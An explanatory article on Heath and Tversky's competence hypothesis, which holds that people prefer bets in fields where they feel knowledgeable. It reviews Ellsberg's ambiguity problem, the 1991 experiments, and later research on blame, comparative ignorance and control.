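# The competence hypothesis: why people prefer to bet where they feel knowledgeable

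## Betting, belief and the hypothesis

The competence hypothesis, from the psychology of decision making, is that when two bets seem equally likely to win, people tend to prefer the one in a field where they feel knowledgeable over the one in a field where they feel ignorant. Heath and Tversky (1991) proposed the hypothesis in *Preference and Belief* and tested it in a series of experiments. Suppose a football fan gives a team a 70% chance of winning. Under the hypothesis, the fan would rather bet on that team than on a lottery with a 70% chance of the same prize, while someone who never watches football but also gives the team a 70% chance would rather take the lottery.

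This preference matters because much of decision theory infers people's beliefs from their bets. Statisticians and economists have treated the bets a person accepts as the measure of how likely that person thinks an event is. If feeling knowledgeable makes a bet more attractive without making the event seem any likelier, then those bets reflect something besides belief.

### Reading beliefs from bets

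The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that the strength of a belief shows in how far a person will go in acting on it. In rough outline, his method of measuring belief offers a person a choice between two bets. One pays $20 if the mayor loses the next election, and the other pays $20 if a red ball comes out of a box of 100 balls. The experimenter varies the number of red balls until the person no longer cares which bet to take. If that happens at 30 red balls, the person's subjective probability that the mayor loses is 30%. Both bets pay the same prize, so the choice should depend only on how likely the person thinks each outcome is, regardless of how much they want $20.

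The statistician Leonard Savage built this idea into a full theory. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) gives the example of a man who has just taken two eggs from the icebox, one brown and one white. We offer him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. If he picks the brown egg, then it is more probable to him that the brown egg is good than that the white one is. Savage thought that simply asking the man which was more probable was a poor method, partly because he doubted that "more probable to me" has a clear meaning on its own, and partly because people's answers may have little to do with how they act. He did accept a halfway method, which is to ask people what they would do in a described situation.

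We can infer a person's beliefs from their bets only if their choices satisfy certain postulates, which Savage set out. One is that the size of the prize should not affect which event the person bets on. The man with the eggs, for example, should not switch from brown to white because the prize has dropped from a dollar to a penny. Another, the "sure-thing principle", is that if two bets pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect the choice between them. When someone's choices satisfy all the postulates, the relation "more probable than" that we infer from them has the properties we expect of probability. In particular, if A is more probable than B, then not-A is less probable than not-B.

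Turning this ordering into numbers requires dividing the future into many small possibilities, which Savage illustrates with a long run of coin tosses. If the future is divided into *n* pieces that are very nearly equal in probability, let *k* be the largest number of them that together are no more probable than the event in question. As *n* grows, *k*/*n* approaches a single value, which is the person's probability for the event. These probabilities are additive, so the probabilities of an event and its opposite always sum to 1. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, the person weights the value of each outcome by these probabilities and chooses the option with the highest total.

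### Ellsberg's two boxes

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described a simple choice in which many people bet in a way that no assignment of probabilities can explain. In the version that Heath and Tversky use, one box holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and a second holds 100 red and green balls in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball without looking and win $20 if it has the colour you bet on. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, in either box. But most would rather draw from the 50–50 box, whether the bet is on red or on green.

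Try to read probabilities off those choices. By the Ramsey and Savage rule, the first preference means

P(red, known box) > P(red, unknown box),

and the second means

P(green, known box) > P(green, unknown box).

Adding the two lines gives

P(red, known) + P(green, known) > P(red, unknown) + P(green, unknown).

But every ball is either red or green, so each side must equal 1 and the inequality cannot hold. For example, a person who gives each colour a 50% chance in the known box might bet as if red and green each had a 45% chance in the unknown box, which leaves 10% assigned to neither colour. The small minority who prefer the unknown box for both colours run into the same contradiction with the inequality reversed.

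Ellsberg gathered his own evidence informally, by asking colleagues and others, but many later experiments confirmed the pattern. He also found that people's preferences were hard to change. Letting them see a small sample from the unknown box, one ball of each colour, reduced their reluctance only a little. A number of thoughtful people, including Savage according to Ellsberg, kept to their choices even after he had shown them the conflict with the postulates.

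On his account, the two boxes differ in the quality of the information a person has about them. He called this quality ambiguity. It depends on the amount, kind, reliability and consistency of the information, and it governs how confident the person can be in any estimate of the odds. Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *Variants of Uncertainty*, give an everyday example. A thumbtack has landed twice on its point and twice on its head. Most observers will put the chance of a head on the next toss at 50%, as they would for a coin, but they feel much surer of the figure for the coin. Ambiguity aversion is the preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones. But according to the research summarised by Goodie and Young (2007) in *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty*, people tend to prefer the ambiguous bet when the chance of winning is very low, and the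 preferences reverse when the bets are about losses.

### From boxes to people's own judgments

Ellsberg expected his idea to apply well beyond urns. He mentioned the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, where information is thin or conflicting. But nearly all the experiments that followed used balls in boxes, or gave people a probability and told them how much to trust it. Heath and Tversky found no study that settled whether people also avoid ambiguity when the vague probability is their own judgment about a football match or a fact of geography.

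Earlier work gave some reason to think that the two cases might differ. Kahneman and Tversky had already distinguished uncertainty that people attribute to the world, such as how a coin will land, from uncertainty that they attribute to their own minds, as when someone is fairly sure which mountain is the tallest in Europe. In the same paper they called deriving beliefs from bets psychologically "unrealistic". A 1988 experiment by David Budescu and colleagues, which Heath and Tversky cite, also fit poorly with a general dislike of vagueness. Subjects priced gambles about the same whether the probability was given as a number, as the shaded part of a circle or as a phrase such as "very likely".

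An early clue came from a 1971 study by William Howell, which Heath and Tversky describe. To win, a subject had to hit a target with a dart and also spin a roulette wheel so that it landed on a marked section. If the subject hit the target 75% of the time and the marked section covered 40% of the wheel, the overall chance of winning was .75 × .4 = .3. Howell varied the two parts while keeping the product constant, for example by pairing a 40% throw with a 75% wheel. The subjects knew the odds on the wheel but did not know their own hit rate exactly, so someone averse to ambiguity should prefer an easy throw and a hard wheel, which leaves as much of the uncertainty as possible on the wheel, where the odds are known. Instead, 87% of the choices favoured skill over chance. John Cohen and Mark Hansel had found essentially the same thing in 1959.

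This is good evidence against a general aversion to ambiguity, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative. Howell matched the gambles on how often people actually hit the target, and people may have believed they were better than that. Suppose a player overrates every throw by ten percentage points. The easy throw with the hard wheel then seems to offer .85 × .4 = .34, and the hard throw with the easy wheel .5 × .75 = .375. The player would choose to rely on skill because it seemed the better bet, even without any special liking for skill. Howell's title called the result "a clear case of overconfidence". To show that people prefer one kind of bet at equal odds, an experimenter has to equate the odds as the bettor sees them.

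### The hypothesis and the matched lottery

Heath and Tversky state their hypothesis with the condition "holding judged probability constant". If a person judges two bets equally likely to win, they will prefer the one on a subject they feel they know to the one on a subject where they feel ignorant. Judged probability here means the figure a person gives when asked directly, which is the method Savage had distrusted. Willingness to bet therefore depends on how likely the event seems, how precise that estimate is, and how well the person feels they understand the subject.

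Heath and Tversky use "competence" to mean a feeling, which covers skill as well as knowledge. It depends on "what we know relative to what can be known". General knowledge, familiarity and experience raise it. Pointing out relevant information that someone lacks lowers it, especially if other people have that information. The comparison with what can be known lets the hypothesis cover Ellsberg's problem too, because the number of red balls in the unknown box is a definite fact that the bettor doesn't know. Heath and Tversky attribute the preference mainly to the credit and blame that people expect for being right or wrong.

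The hypothesis implies that a person may prefer to bet on A rather than B while judging B to be at least as probable as A. To look for such cases, Heath and Tversky used a matched lottery, a chance bet with odds set to the person's own stated probability. For example, someone answers a general knowledge question and reports being 75% confident in the answer. The experimenter then offers a choice between two bets with the same prize. The judgment bet pays if the answer is right, and the lottery pays if the person draws a chip numbered 1 to 75 from a bag of chips numbered 1 to 100. Ramsey adjusted the box until the person was indifferent and took the result as the person's belief. Heath and Tversky started with the stated belief, filled the bag to match it, and tested whether the person was indifferent.

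Whether the judgment bet is a wise choice depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. People are well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the answers to which they assign a 60% probability are right. They are overconfident if their stated probabilities are higher than their hit rate. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) identifies three ways researchers had used that word; here it means overestimating one's own chance of success. With a $20 prize, the 75% lottery is worth $15 on average. If only 60% of a person's "75%" answers are right, the judgment bet is worth $12, an average of $3 less. For a well-calibrated person, the two bets are worth the same on average. An underconfident person does better with the judgment bet, even if they chose it only because it felt more comfortable.

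The matched lottery deals with the problem in Howell's design, since a person who overrates their answers also gets a more generous lottery. But people might still prefer the judgment bet because they like tasks in which skill matters, whether or not they have the skill themselves. Goodie and Young distinguish competence from control. A task has control if people can get better at it, as they can at throwing darts or answering questions but not at drawing chips. Competence requires that the person betting has already got better at the task. Only the competence hypothesis implies that the preference should disappear when someone is bad at a learnable task.

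### Five predictions

Let *P* be the judged probability, and let *C* be the percentage of choices that go to the judgment bet over the matched lottery. Before turning to their data, Heath and Tversky worked out what five hypotheses imply about how *C* changes as *P* rises.

| Hypothesis | Predicted *C* as *P* rises | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Flat at 50% | The two bets have equal odds and equal prizes, so people are indifferent |
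| Ambiguity aversion | Flat, below 50% | The lottery's odds are clear and a person's own judgment is always somewhat vague |
| Chance aversion | Flat, above 50% | People prefer their own judgment to a chance device, whatever the odds |
| Regression | Falls | In choosing, people treat their stated probabilities as less extreme than they are |
| Competence | Rises, except at 100% | Higher confidence usually goes with more knowledge |

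Under the regression hypothesis, people bet as if their probability judgments were less extreme than the ones they state. Someone who says 90% might act as if the figure were 80%, and someone who says 30% might act as if it were 35%. The lottery's odds are given explicitly, so they are not adjusted this way. The judgment bet would then look relatively good at low probabilities and relatively poor at high ones. A model of judgment under ambiguity that Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth published in 1985 leads to the same prediction. In that model, people start from an initial estimate and adjust it by imagining other values.

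High probabilities provide the sharpest test. At low probabilities, ambiguity aversion and the competence hypothesis both predict that people will choose the lottery, so a low *C* there does not distinguish between them. At a judged probability of 80% or 90%, their predictions conflict, and the competence hypothesis also makes a different prediction from regression. The exception at 100% makes sense because a matched lottery with 100 winning chips out of 100 guarantees the prize, so a bet on an answer cannot be better, however confident the person is.

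A rising curve would not be conclusive, because the fifth prediction uses confidence as a stand-in for knowledge. The two often go together in a quiz on mixed subjects, where a low figure usually means that the person is guessing. But a racing fan may give a horse a 20% chance and know a great deal about why. If *C* rose with *P*, one could still argue that people use the probability scale in a distorted way when they state their confidence, and that felt knowledge has nothing to do with the rise. After their first experiment, Heath and Tversky therefore began asking people separately how much they knew.

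## What the 1991 experiments found

Heath and Tversky ran five experiments, most of which addressed an explanation the previous one had left open. In the first four, people stated how likely they were to be right and then chose among bets with those odds. In the fifth, people only named prices, so its result does not depend on how they use the probability scale.

### General knowledge

In the first experiment, 55 students answered four-option questions on subjects such as history, geography or sports. After picking an answer, each student rated their confidence in it from 25%, a pure guess, to 100%. The instructions explained calibration and warned that both overconfidence and underconfidence would reduce earnings. The student then chose between betting on the answer and taking the matched lottery. Twenty-six students came from introductory economics classes and played for money. They were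 paid $1.50 for each winning bet on ten randomly chosen questions and earned about $8.50 on average. The other 29 were psychology students who took part for course credit.

The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the judgment bet.

| Stated confidence | Paid students | Unpaid students |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Between 50% and 75% | 42% | 43% |
| 75% to 100% | 55% | 69% |

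Overall, the students preferred to bet on the lottery when their confidence was below about 65% and on their own answer when it was higher. Of the five hypotheses, only competence predicts that the preference for betting on one's own answer rises with confidence. Individually, 72% of the students tended to choose that bet more often when they were more confident.

The evidence that confidence matters is stronger than the evidence that confident people prefer their own answer to the lottery. In the top confidence band, the paid group bet on their own answer in 55% of 168 choices, which is too close to half to rule out indifference, even if we treat every choice as independent. The unpaid group did so in 69% of 140 choices, well above half. Both figures may understate the preference at 80% or 90% confidence, because the top band includes answers rated at 100%, where the hypothesis makes an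 exception. The experiment cannot show whether real money weakens the effect, because the two groups came from different courses, so the difference between them could come from the students rather than the payment.

Heath and Tversky then repeated the experiment with lotteries whose odds were six percentage points better or worse than the student's stated confidence. When students were at least 75% confident, they still chose the judgment bet 70% of the time, even though the lottery's odds were six points better. When they were at most 50% confident, they chose the lottery 52% of the time, even though its odds were six points worse. These sacrifices were small, since six points are worth nine cents with a $1.50 prize.

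The confident students usually picked the worse bet. The paid group averaged 60% confidence and got 47% of the questions right, and the unpaid group averaged 53% and got 43% right. Most of this overconfidence was at the highest confidence ratings, where students most often turned down the lottery.

On half the questions, students chose whether to bet against their own answers. Someone who was 65% sure of answer A, for example, chose between a bet that A was wrong and a lottery with a 35% chance of winning. Students chose the bet against their answer only 40.5% of the time, and this share did not change systematically with their confidence. Heath and Tversky concluded that people prefer betting on their beliefs to betting against them, as one would expect if they want credit for being right. They also acknowledged a simpler possibility, that people prefer a bet on one answer to a bet on any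 of three.

The second reading deserves some weight, because the first was probably an afterthought. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report to the Air Force office that funded the research, includes an earlier draft of the paper. There, the two researchers wrote that they had added the reversed bets mainly to balance the payoffs, and they left those bets out of the analysis.

### Football games and the 1988 election

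The second experiment included a separate five-point rating of knowledge, to rule out a distorted use of the probability scale. It also used future events instead of quiz questions. One group of students predicted the winners of 14 football games a week for five weeks. Another group, 100 volunteer workers at the Republican National Convention in August 1988, gave the probability that George Bush would carry each of 13 states in the November election.

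In both groups, the share choosing the judgment bet again rose with judged probability. At the same judged probability, people also chose it more often for the games and states they felt they knew well. A distorted scale cannot easily explain this gap, because if people say 80% when they mean 90%, the judgment bet will look better than an 80% lottery for familiar and unfamiliar games alike. When asked about their home state, 70% of the convention volunteers preferred to bet on their prediction.

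Heath and Tversky show the size of the knowledge effect only in graphs. They fitted the best curves that never switch between rising and falling, so the steady rise is partly a product of the method. Better evidence for the rise is that only 5% of the people in each study showed a negative correlation between judged probability and choosing the judgment bet.

The paper describes 20 students in the football sample but reports a statistical test with 77 degrees of freedom, which would normally mean 78 people. (The same kind of test has 99 degrees of freedom for the 100 volunteers and 54 for the 55 students in the first experiment.) The journal did not introduce the discrepancy, since the draft that Tversky enclosed has the same two numbers. The count of students may be wrong, or the researchers may have treated each student's predictions for each week as a separate case, which could give up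 to 100 cases. If they did, the cases were not independent and the test overstates the strength of the evidence.

The election study does not have this problem, but its Republican volunteers were betting on a Republican candidate. The draft notes that people may not be equally willing to bet on two events they consider equally likely if they care about the outcome for its own sake, as with a favourite football team. Partisanship might have made bets on Bush more attractive in general, but it is harder to see why it would favour the states the volunteers knew best.

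As in the first experiment, people did not gain by betting on their own judgment. Those bets won 64% of the time in football and 78% in the election, while the lotteries won 73% and 80%.

### Long shots

The football games and state contests each had two possible winners, so people always gave their favourite at least an even chance. People may simply bet on their own judgment whenever they think they are probably right. To test this, Heath and Tversky needed questions on which someone could know a lot and still expect to be wrong.

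They gave 108 students 12 open-ended questions about the future, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture, which team would win the Super Bowl, and which class the student would get their highest grade in next quarter. For each question, the students wrote a guess, estimated the chance it would be right, and rated their knowledge of the area as high or low. They then chose between the judgment bet and the matched lottery. The percentages choosing the judgment bet were as follows.

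| Rated knowledge | Judged probability below 50% | Judged probability 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 36% | 58% |
| High | 61% | 69% |

The 61% is the most important result because it shows that students who felt they knew the area tended to prefer their own guess to a lottery with the same odds, even when they expected the guess to be wrong. Feeling knowledgeable raised this preference by 25 percentage points for the long shots and 11 points for the likelier guesses.

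Some of the 25 points may come from confidence. "Below 50%" covers both a 5% guess and a 45% guess, and students who felt knowledgeable probably gave higher numbers within that range. The question about grades also involves control, which Goodie and Young distinguish from competence, because students can work harder in the class they named.

The 58% fits the hypothesis less well, because students tended to prefer their own guess even in areas where they claimed little knowledge. But someone who knows little about films in general may still feel well informed about this year's favourite, and a rating of the whole area would not show that.

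### Strong and weak areas

For the fourth experiment, Heath and Tversky sorted people by self-rated expertise before asking for any predictions. They had 110 psychology students rate their knowledge of politics and football on a nine-point scale, and invited the 25 who put one subject above the midpoint and the other below it. Of these, 23 took part, 12 who rated themselves higher in politics and 11 in football.

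In the first session, each student predicted 20 football games and the results of the 1988 presidential election in various states, and gave a probability for each prediction. To encourage honest numbers, the experimenters used the Brier scoring rule, which sets a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction comes true, 0 if it does not). Suppose a student believes the probability is *p* but states *r*. The expected penalty is

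*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²,

which is smallest when *r* = *p*. For example, a student who believes 70% can expect a penalty of .21 for saying so and .25 for saying 90%.

In the second session, the students ranked sets of three bets with equal judged probabilities: a prediction from their strong area, a prediction from their weak area, and a chance lottery. They knew they would usually play the bet they ranked first, but one time in five they would play their second choice instead. A mean rank closer to 1 indicates a more popular bet.

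| Bet | Mean rank | Ranked first | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong area | 1.64 | 56% | 60% |
| Chance | 2.12 | 21% | 69% |
| Weak area | 2.23 | 23% | 64% |

Ambiguity aversion could explain why students ranked the lottery above bets in their weak area, but not why they ranked bets in their strong area above the lottery, since those odds were also vague. These preferences varied little with the judged probability, except that at 100% the students preferred the lottery.

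The most popular bet, on the students' strong area, was the least likely to win. The lottery's odds came from the students' own estimates, so its 69% win rate reflects their average stated confidence. They were therefore overconfident by about nine percentage points in their strong area and five in their weak one. Heath and Tversky put the loss from betting on the strong area at 15% of expected earnings. With the rounded win rates, the loss is 9 out of 69, or about 13%. Dividing by 60 instead gives 15%, but that compares the loss with what the students were left with. The students did not knowingly give up this money, because by their own estimates all three bets were equally good.

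This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, and it comes from 23 students. At 20 sets of bets each, they would have ranked 460 sets, but the rankings in the paper add up to 345, or exactly 15 each. There is no explanation in the paper for the difference. Some predictions also appeared in more than one set, so the rankings provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Heath and Tversky found a similar preference with numerical estimates. They asked 93 people for ranges that they were 80% sure contained quantities such as the driving distance from San Francisco to Los Angeles. In most choices, people preferred betting on their own range to playing a lottery with an 80% chance of winning. But the ranges were too narrow, and bets on them won only 69% of the time, so they paid about 14% less than the lottery would have.

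### Prices for opposite bets

In the fifth experiment, 68 students stated how much cash each of 12 bets was worth to them. Each bet paid $15 if a particular proposition was true. Half the propositions were about things Stanford students probably knew something about, such as whether the air distance between New York and San Francisco is more than 2,500 miles. The others were about less familiar matters, such as whether Beijing and Bangkok are more than 3,000 miles apart. For every proposition, a different group of students priced the opposite bet. To give the students a reason to answer carefully, the experimenters said they would pick one pair of bets and let a few students play whichever of the two they had priced higher.

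This design doesn't require anyone to state a probability. If a student thinks a proposition has probability *p*, the bet on it is worth 15*p* dollars on average, and the bet against it is worth 15(1 − *p*). The average of the two is $7.50, whatever *p* is. Knowing more about a subject should make a student value one side more and the other side less, without changing the average.

But the average was higher for the familiar subjects ($7.12) than for the unfamiliar ones ($5.96), and this held in 11 of the 12 problems. Heath and Tversky call the difference of $1.16 a competence premium of nearly 20%. For comparison, the students valued a coin toss for the same prize at $7.

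The $7.50 figure is based on the assumption that people's prices rise in proportion to probability. If they do not, the averages could differ just because students were surer about the familiar subjects, with probabilities closer to 0 or 1. In the draft that Tversky enclosed, the researchers checked for this by dropping four problems in which the average prices of the two opposite bets were $3 or more apart. The averages were then $7.17 and $5.78, a slightly larger gap than before.

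They also ran a test that uses only the order of the prices. Let H be a familiar proposition and L an unfamiliar one. If someone prefers betting on H to betting on L, and also prefers betting on not-H to betting on not-L, no probabilities can fit those choices. The reason is the same as in Ellsberg's two boxes, with the familiar proposition in place of the known box.

Since different students priced the four bets, the researchers compared median prices. In five of the 12 problems, the median for the familiar subject was higher on one side of the bet and at least as high on the other. The reverse did not occur in any problem. For example, the median price was $7.50 for a bet that more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates receive campus housing, and $10 for the opposite bet. The corresponding medians for the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, with a 70% threshold, were $3 and $7. The Stanford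 prices add up to $17.50, although someone who held both bets would receive exactly $15. When the researchers compared all the individual prices instead of the medians, the results favoured the familiar subject in ten problems and the unfamiliar one in one, with one tie.

The fifth experiment supports a somewhat different claim from the fourth. In the fourth, students ranked bets in their strong area 0.48 of a rank ahead of chance and bets in their weak area only 0.11 behind it, so most of the effect was an attraction to the strong area. In the fifth, students priced familiar bets only 12 cents above the coin toss and unfamiliar bets $1.04 below it, so most of the price difference came from the lower value they put on unfamiliar bets. The paper reports no test of whether the 12 cents differs from zero.

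The difference may come from what counted as knowledge. In the fourth experiment, students bet on their own predictions in a subject they had named as a strength. In the fifth, the experimenters supplied the propositions and assumed which ones would be familiar. A student may know more about the distance to New York than about distances in Asia without feeling expert in either.

### Whether the stated probabilities were biased

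These choices could also be explained by misstated probabilities rather than a preference for betting on what one knows. Perhaps people state probabilities that are too low for subjects they know and too high for subjects they don't, but bet according to what they really believe. A football fan who says 70% but feels 80% sure has a good reason to bet on the prediction rather than on a 70% lottery.

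Heath and Tversky offer three replies. The first is that understating probabilities should make people less overconfident in their strong area, but the fourth experiment found the opposite. This is a good answer to the claim that the stated probabilities were too low compared with how often people were right, but a weaker answer to the claim that they were too low compared with what people privately believed. A fan who feels 80% sure, says 70% and is right 60% of the time has understated his belief but is overconfident by either number.

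Their second reply is that, under a scoring rule like the one in the fourth experiment, stating a probability is a kind of bet, so we have no reason to trust it less than a choice. The rule does reward honesty, but only weakly when the misstatements are small. By the formula above, understating one's belief by ten percentage points raises the expected penalty by only .01, out of a maximum of 1.

The third reply is that the fifth experiment found the effect without asking for probabilities. That avoids bias in how people report their beliefs, but the conclusion still depends on the assumption that their beliefs in a proposition and its opposite add up to 100%. Later research casts doubt on this assumption. *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, 1999) identified conditions in which people's probabilities for a complete set of possibilities add up to less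 than 100%. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues, 2001) found totals both above and below 100% when there were just two possibilities.

Suppose two students who know nothing about housing in Las Vegas each see only one side of a bet. One might see little reason to believe that the share is above 70%, and the other might see just as little reason to believe that it is below. Both would offer a low price because their proposition seemed unlikely, and neither would notice the conflict. This could account for much of the discount on unfamiliar subjects, but it does not explain the rankings in the fourth experiment, where the students had already given a probability for each prediction and the competing bets had the same stated odds.

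## Why felt knowledge changes the choice

If people prefer bets in their strong area even when the stated odds are the same, those bets must offer something besides a chance at the prize, or spare them something unpleasant. Heath and Tversky thought the main reason was credit and blame. Other researchers have studied whether the preference depends on someone else knowing more, on whether people could get better at the task, or on whether anyone could know the answer at all.

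### Credit and blame

On Heath and Tversky's account, a bet brings pride or embarrassment as well as money, depending on how people explain the result.

| Bet | After a win | After a loss | Balance of credit and blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert on their own subject | Credit for knowledge | Often put down to chance | Most favourable |
| Chance lottery | Luck | Luck | In between |
| Novice on an unfamiliar subject | Luck | Blame for ignorance | Least favourable |

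A football expert can take credit for a correct prediction and call a wrong one an upset. Someone who never watches football looks lucky when right and ignorant when wrong.

Heath and Tversky give no formula, but a simple one shows how this could affect choices. Suppose the credit for being right is worth *c* dollars to the bettor, and the blame for being wrong costs *b*. At a judged probability of *p*, the judgment bet is better than the matched lottery when

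*pc* > (1 − *p*)*b*, which means *p* > *b*/(*b* + *c*).

An expert with *c* = $2 and *b* = $1 would bet on any prediction with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. A novice with the two values reversed would need more than a two-in-three chance. This fits the 1991 results for long shots, where students who felt knowledgeable often bet on guesses they expected to be wrong. It fits the fourth experiment less well. If *c* and *b* are fixed, the preference for the strong area should grow with the judged probability, but in that experiment it varied little. Perhaps people get less credit for predictions that seemed obvious.

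The account applies to educated guesses. Heath and Tversky accept that experts are probably more embarrassed than novices when they get wrong something they were supposed to know. They also mention a simpler explanation, that people have learned from experience that they do better in situations they understand, and still prefer those situations when the odds are equal. The 1991 betting results fit either explanation.

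To separate knowledge from ambiguity, Heath and Tversky asked 184 people to choose between two guesses about a randomly selected stock. They could guess whether it would rise or fall tomorrow, or whether it had risen or fallen yesterday, without checking the newspaper. A correct guess won $5. Most people (67%) chose to guess about tomorrow. Ambiguity aversion cannot explain this, because the odds are equally vague for both days. But a wrong guess about yesterday, unlike one about tomorrow, shows ignorance of something other people already know.

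In a 1970 experiment, Rothbart and Snyder found that people bet more on a die before the roll than after it, while the result was still hidden. They suggested that people felt they could influence a future roll, but this explanation is less plausible for the stock market. In 1990, Brun and Teigen found that most people thought being right would be more satisfying, and being wrong less uncomfortable, if they guessed before an event rather than after it. That is closer to direct evidence about credit and blame, although it relies on what people say they would feel.

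In *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986) used five experiments to test six explanations of why people avoid ambiguity. Only the expectation that others would evaluate the decision affected people's choices, leading them to pick the option that was easiest to justify. People avoided the box with unknown contents more when they expected others to see what was in it.

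*Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum, 2021) describes a 2008 study by Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker that replicated the effect of observers on ambiguity aversion. Ambiguity aversion shrank or disappeared when observers did not know which outcome the bettor wanted, and so could not tell a good result from a bad one. The aversion was stronger in people who scored higher on a scale of fear of negative evaluation.

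Yiu's master's thesis, *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986* (2022), reports a replication with 804 online participants. It was preregistered, meaning that the hypotheses and analysis were fixed in advance. The replication appears to be the same project as a registered report by Yiu and Feldman, which reviewers approved before any data existed, according to PCI RR's *Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance* (2022). Two searches turned up no final version of that report.

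The thesis supports the role of evaluation by others, with a large effect of 1.41 standard deviations. It also supports two factors that had no effect on choices in 1986: anticipated regret (1.43 standard deviations) and the suspicion that the ambiguous option is biased against the person choosing. The effect size for suspicion (Cohen's *h* = 2.66) implies that one of the percentages compared was at least 94% and the other at most 6%. With a gap that large, the test may have made the threat of a rigged bet obvious, so the result is weak evidence of how much suspicion matters in an ordinary experiment. The result for regret fits Heath and Tversky's view that people also judge themselves, in which case felt competence could affect bets that nobody else sees.

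These studies of observers support the claim that people avoid blame. They do not test whether the prospect of credit attracts experts to their own subject, because nobody betting on an unknown box has expertise to show. Some evidence supports an earlier step in the argument. In unpublished work that Fox and colleagues cite, people gave more credit and blame for predictions about knowable things, such as trivia answers, and attributed the results of coin tosses to luck.

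### Comparative ignorance

People may feel ignorant only when something reminds them of what they don't know. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, proposed that ambiguity aversion arises when people compare a vague bet with a clearer one, or themselves with people who know more.

They asked 141 Stanford students how much they would pay for a ticket that won $100 if they correctly guessed the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. As with Ellsberg's boxes, one bag had a 50–50 mix of colours and the other an unknown mix. Some students priced a ticket for each bag, while others saw only one bag. The average prices were as follows.

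| Students | Known mix | Unknown mix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priced both bags | $24.34 | $14.85 | $9.49 |
| Priced one bag | $17.94 | $18.42 | −$0.48 |

When students saw only one bag, the difference in price disappeared. Seeing both bags lowered the price they would pay for the unknown bag by $3.57 and raised the price they would pay for the known bag by $6.40. So most of the change came from the known bag looking better beside the unknown one.

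Later studies disagree about whether the aversion disappears completely. Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, found that people still paid less for unknown bets when they evaluated known and unknown bets separately, although the gap was larger when they evaluated them together. Dolan and Jones, in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, had 93 people value gambles with a range of likelihoods and found no support for comparative ignorance. But *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* extends the hypothesis to markets and reports support for it. The evidence that comparison increases ambiguity aversion is stronger than the evidence that the aversion requires comparison.

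Comparison also affects bets on real events. Fox and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Fox and Weber in which people found a bet on a Russian election more attractive after thinking about an election in the Dominican Republic, which they knew less about, than after thinking about one in the United States. Thinking about the other countries taught them nothing about Russia, so the study suggests felt competence can change while knowledge stays the same.

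Students in the fourth experiment of the 1991 study ranked their bets side by side, which may have made the effects larger. A person considering just one of those bets might feel less drawn to their strong area, or less put off by their weak one.

Other people's knowledge can matter too. In a 2002 study by Chow and Sarin, people bet on which of two apples had more seeds. They would pay more to bet before anyone had cut the apples open than after someone else had counted the seeds.

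Blame could explain this, but so could ordinary caution about betting when someone else knows the answer. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference*, points out that in typical Ellsberg experiments other people know the odds and the subject doesn't. It makes sense to avoid betting against them. When Chen removed this difference in information but kept the odds unknown, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet, whereas in Fox and Tversky's result the aversion only disappeared. Chen's result also suggests that some of the aversion in Ellsberg's problem is reasonable, even if the experimenter doesn't intend to cheat.

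### Control

People might bet on their own answers because they have control, meaning they can get better at the task, rather than because they feel competent. Goodie and Young tested the two explanations against each other.

In their first experiment, 226 students answered questions such as which of two US states had more people, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then accepted or rejected a series of bets that were fair if their confidence was well calibrated. In one version, a student who was 75% confident chose between 100 points for certain and a bet that paid 133 points if the answer was right. Since .75 × 133 is about 100, both options were worth about the same on average. In another version, the student could take a bet that won 100 points if the answer was right and lost 300 if it was wrong, or decline and keep the same score.

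Half the students knew they were betting on their answers. The other half saw bets that appeared to depend on a random number, with the chance of winning equal to the confidence they had stated earlier. They actually won if their earlier answer was right. The two groups' bets therefore had the same statistical properties and differed only in what appeared to decide the outcome.

Students who knew they were betting on their answers accepted 75.8% of the bets, compared with 55.5% in the other group. The difference appeared at every level of confidence. Comparative ignorance does not easily explain it, because each student saw only one kind of bet.

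The second experiment tested whether skill made a further difference. Five groups, 264 students in total, answered questions on different topics. Students comparing driving distances from Athens, Georgia, where the university is, got about 85% right, while those comparing city populations got about 70%. The more accurate groups accepted more bets, but they were also more confident, and at the same confidence level they did not consistently bet more. Within the groups, more accurate students were slightly more willing to bet in one version of the experiment (a correlation of .18) but not in the other.

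This is weaker evidence against the competence hypothesis than it may seem, because the hypothesis is about feeling knowledgeable, but Goodie and Young sorted people by accuracy. A student who gets 70% of questions about American cities right may still feel knowledgeable about them. Even the hardest topic was probably more familiar to these students than football was to the 1991 students who rated their knowledge of it below the midpoint.

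In a third experiment, Goodie and Young did ask students how competent they felt. The 92 students betting on their answers rated themselves slightly less competent than the 93 who saw apparently random bets, but they accepted far more bets, 71.9% against 45.6%. They also thought they could do much more to improve within a week than the other group did. This supports control as an explanation for the gap between the groups. But Goodie and Young reported only group averages for these ratings, which cannot show whether students who felt more competent were more willing to bet on their answers.

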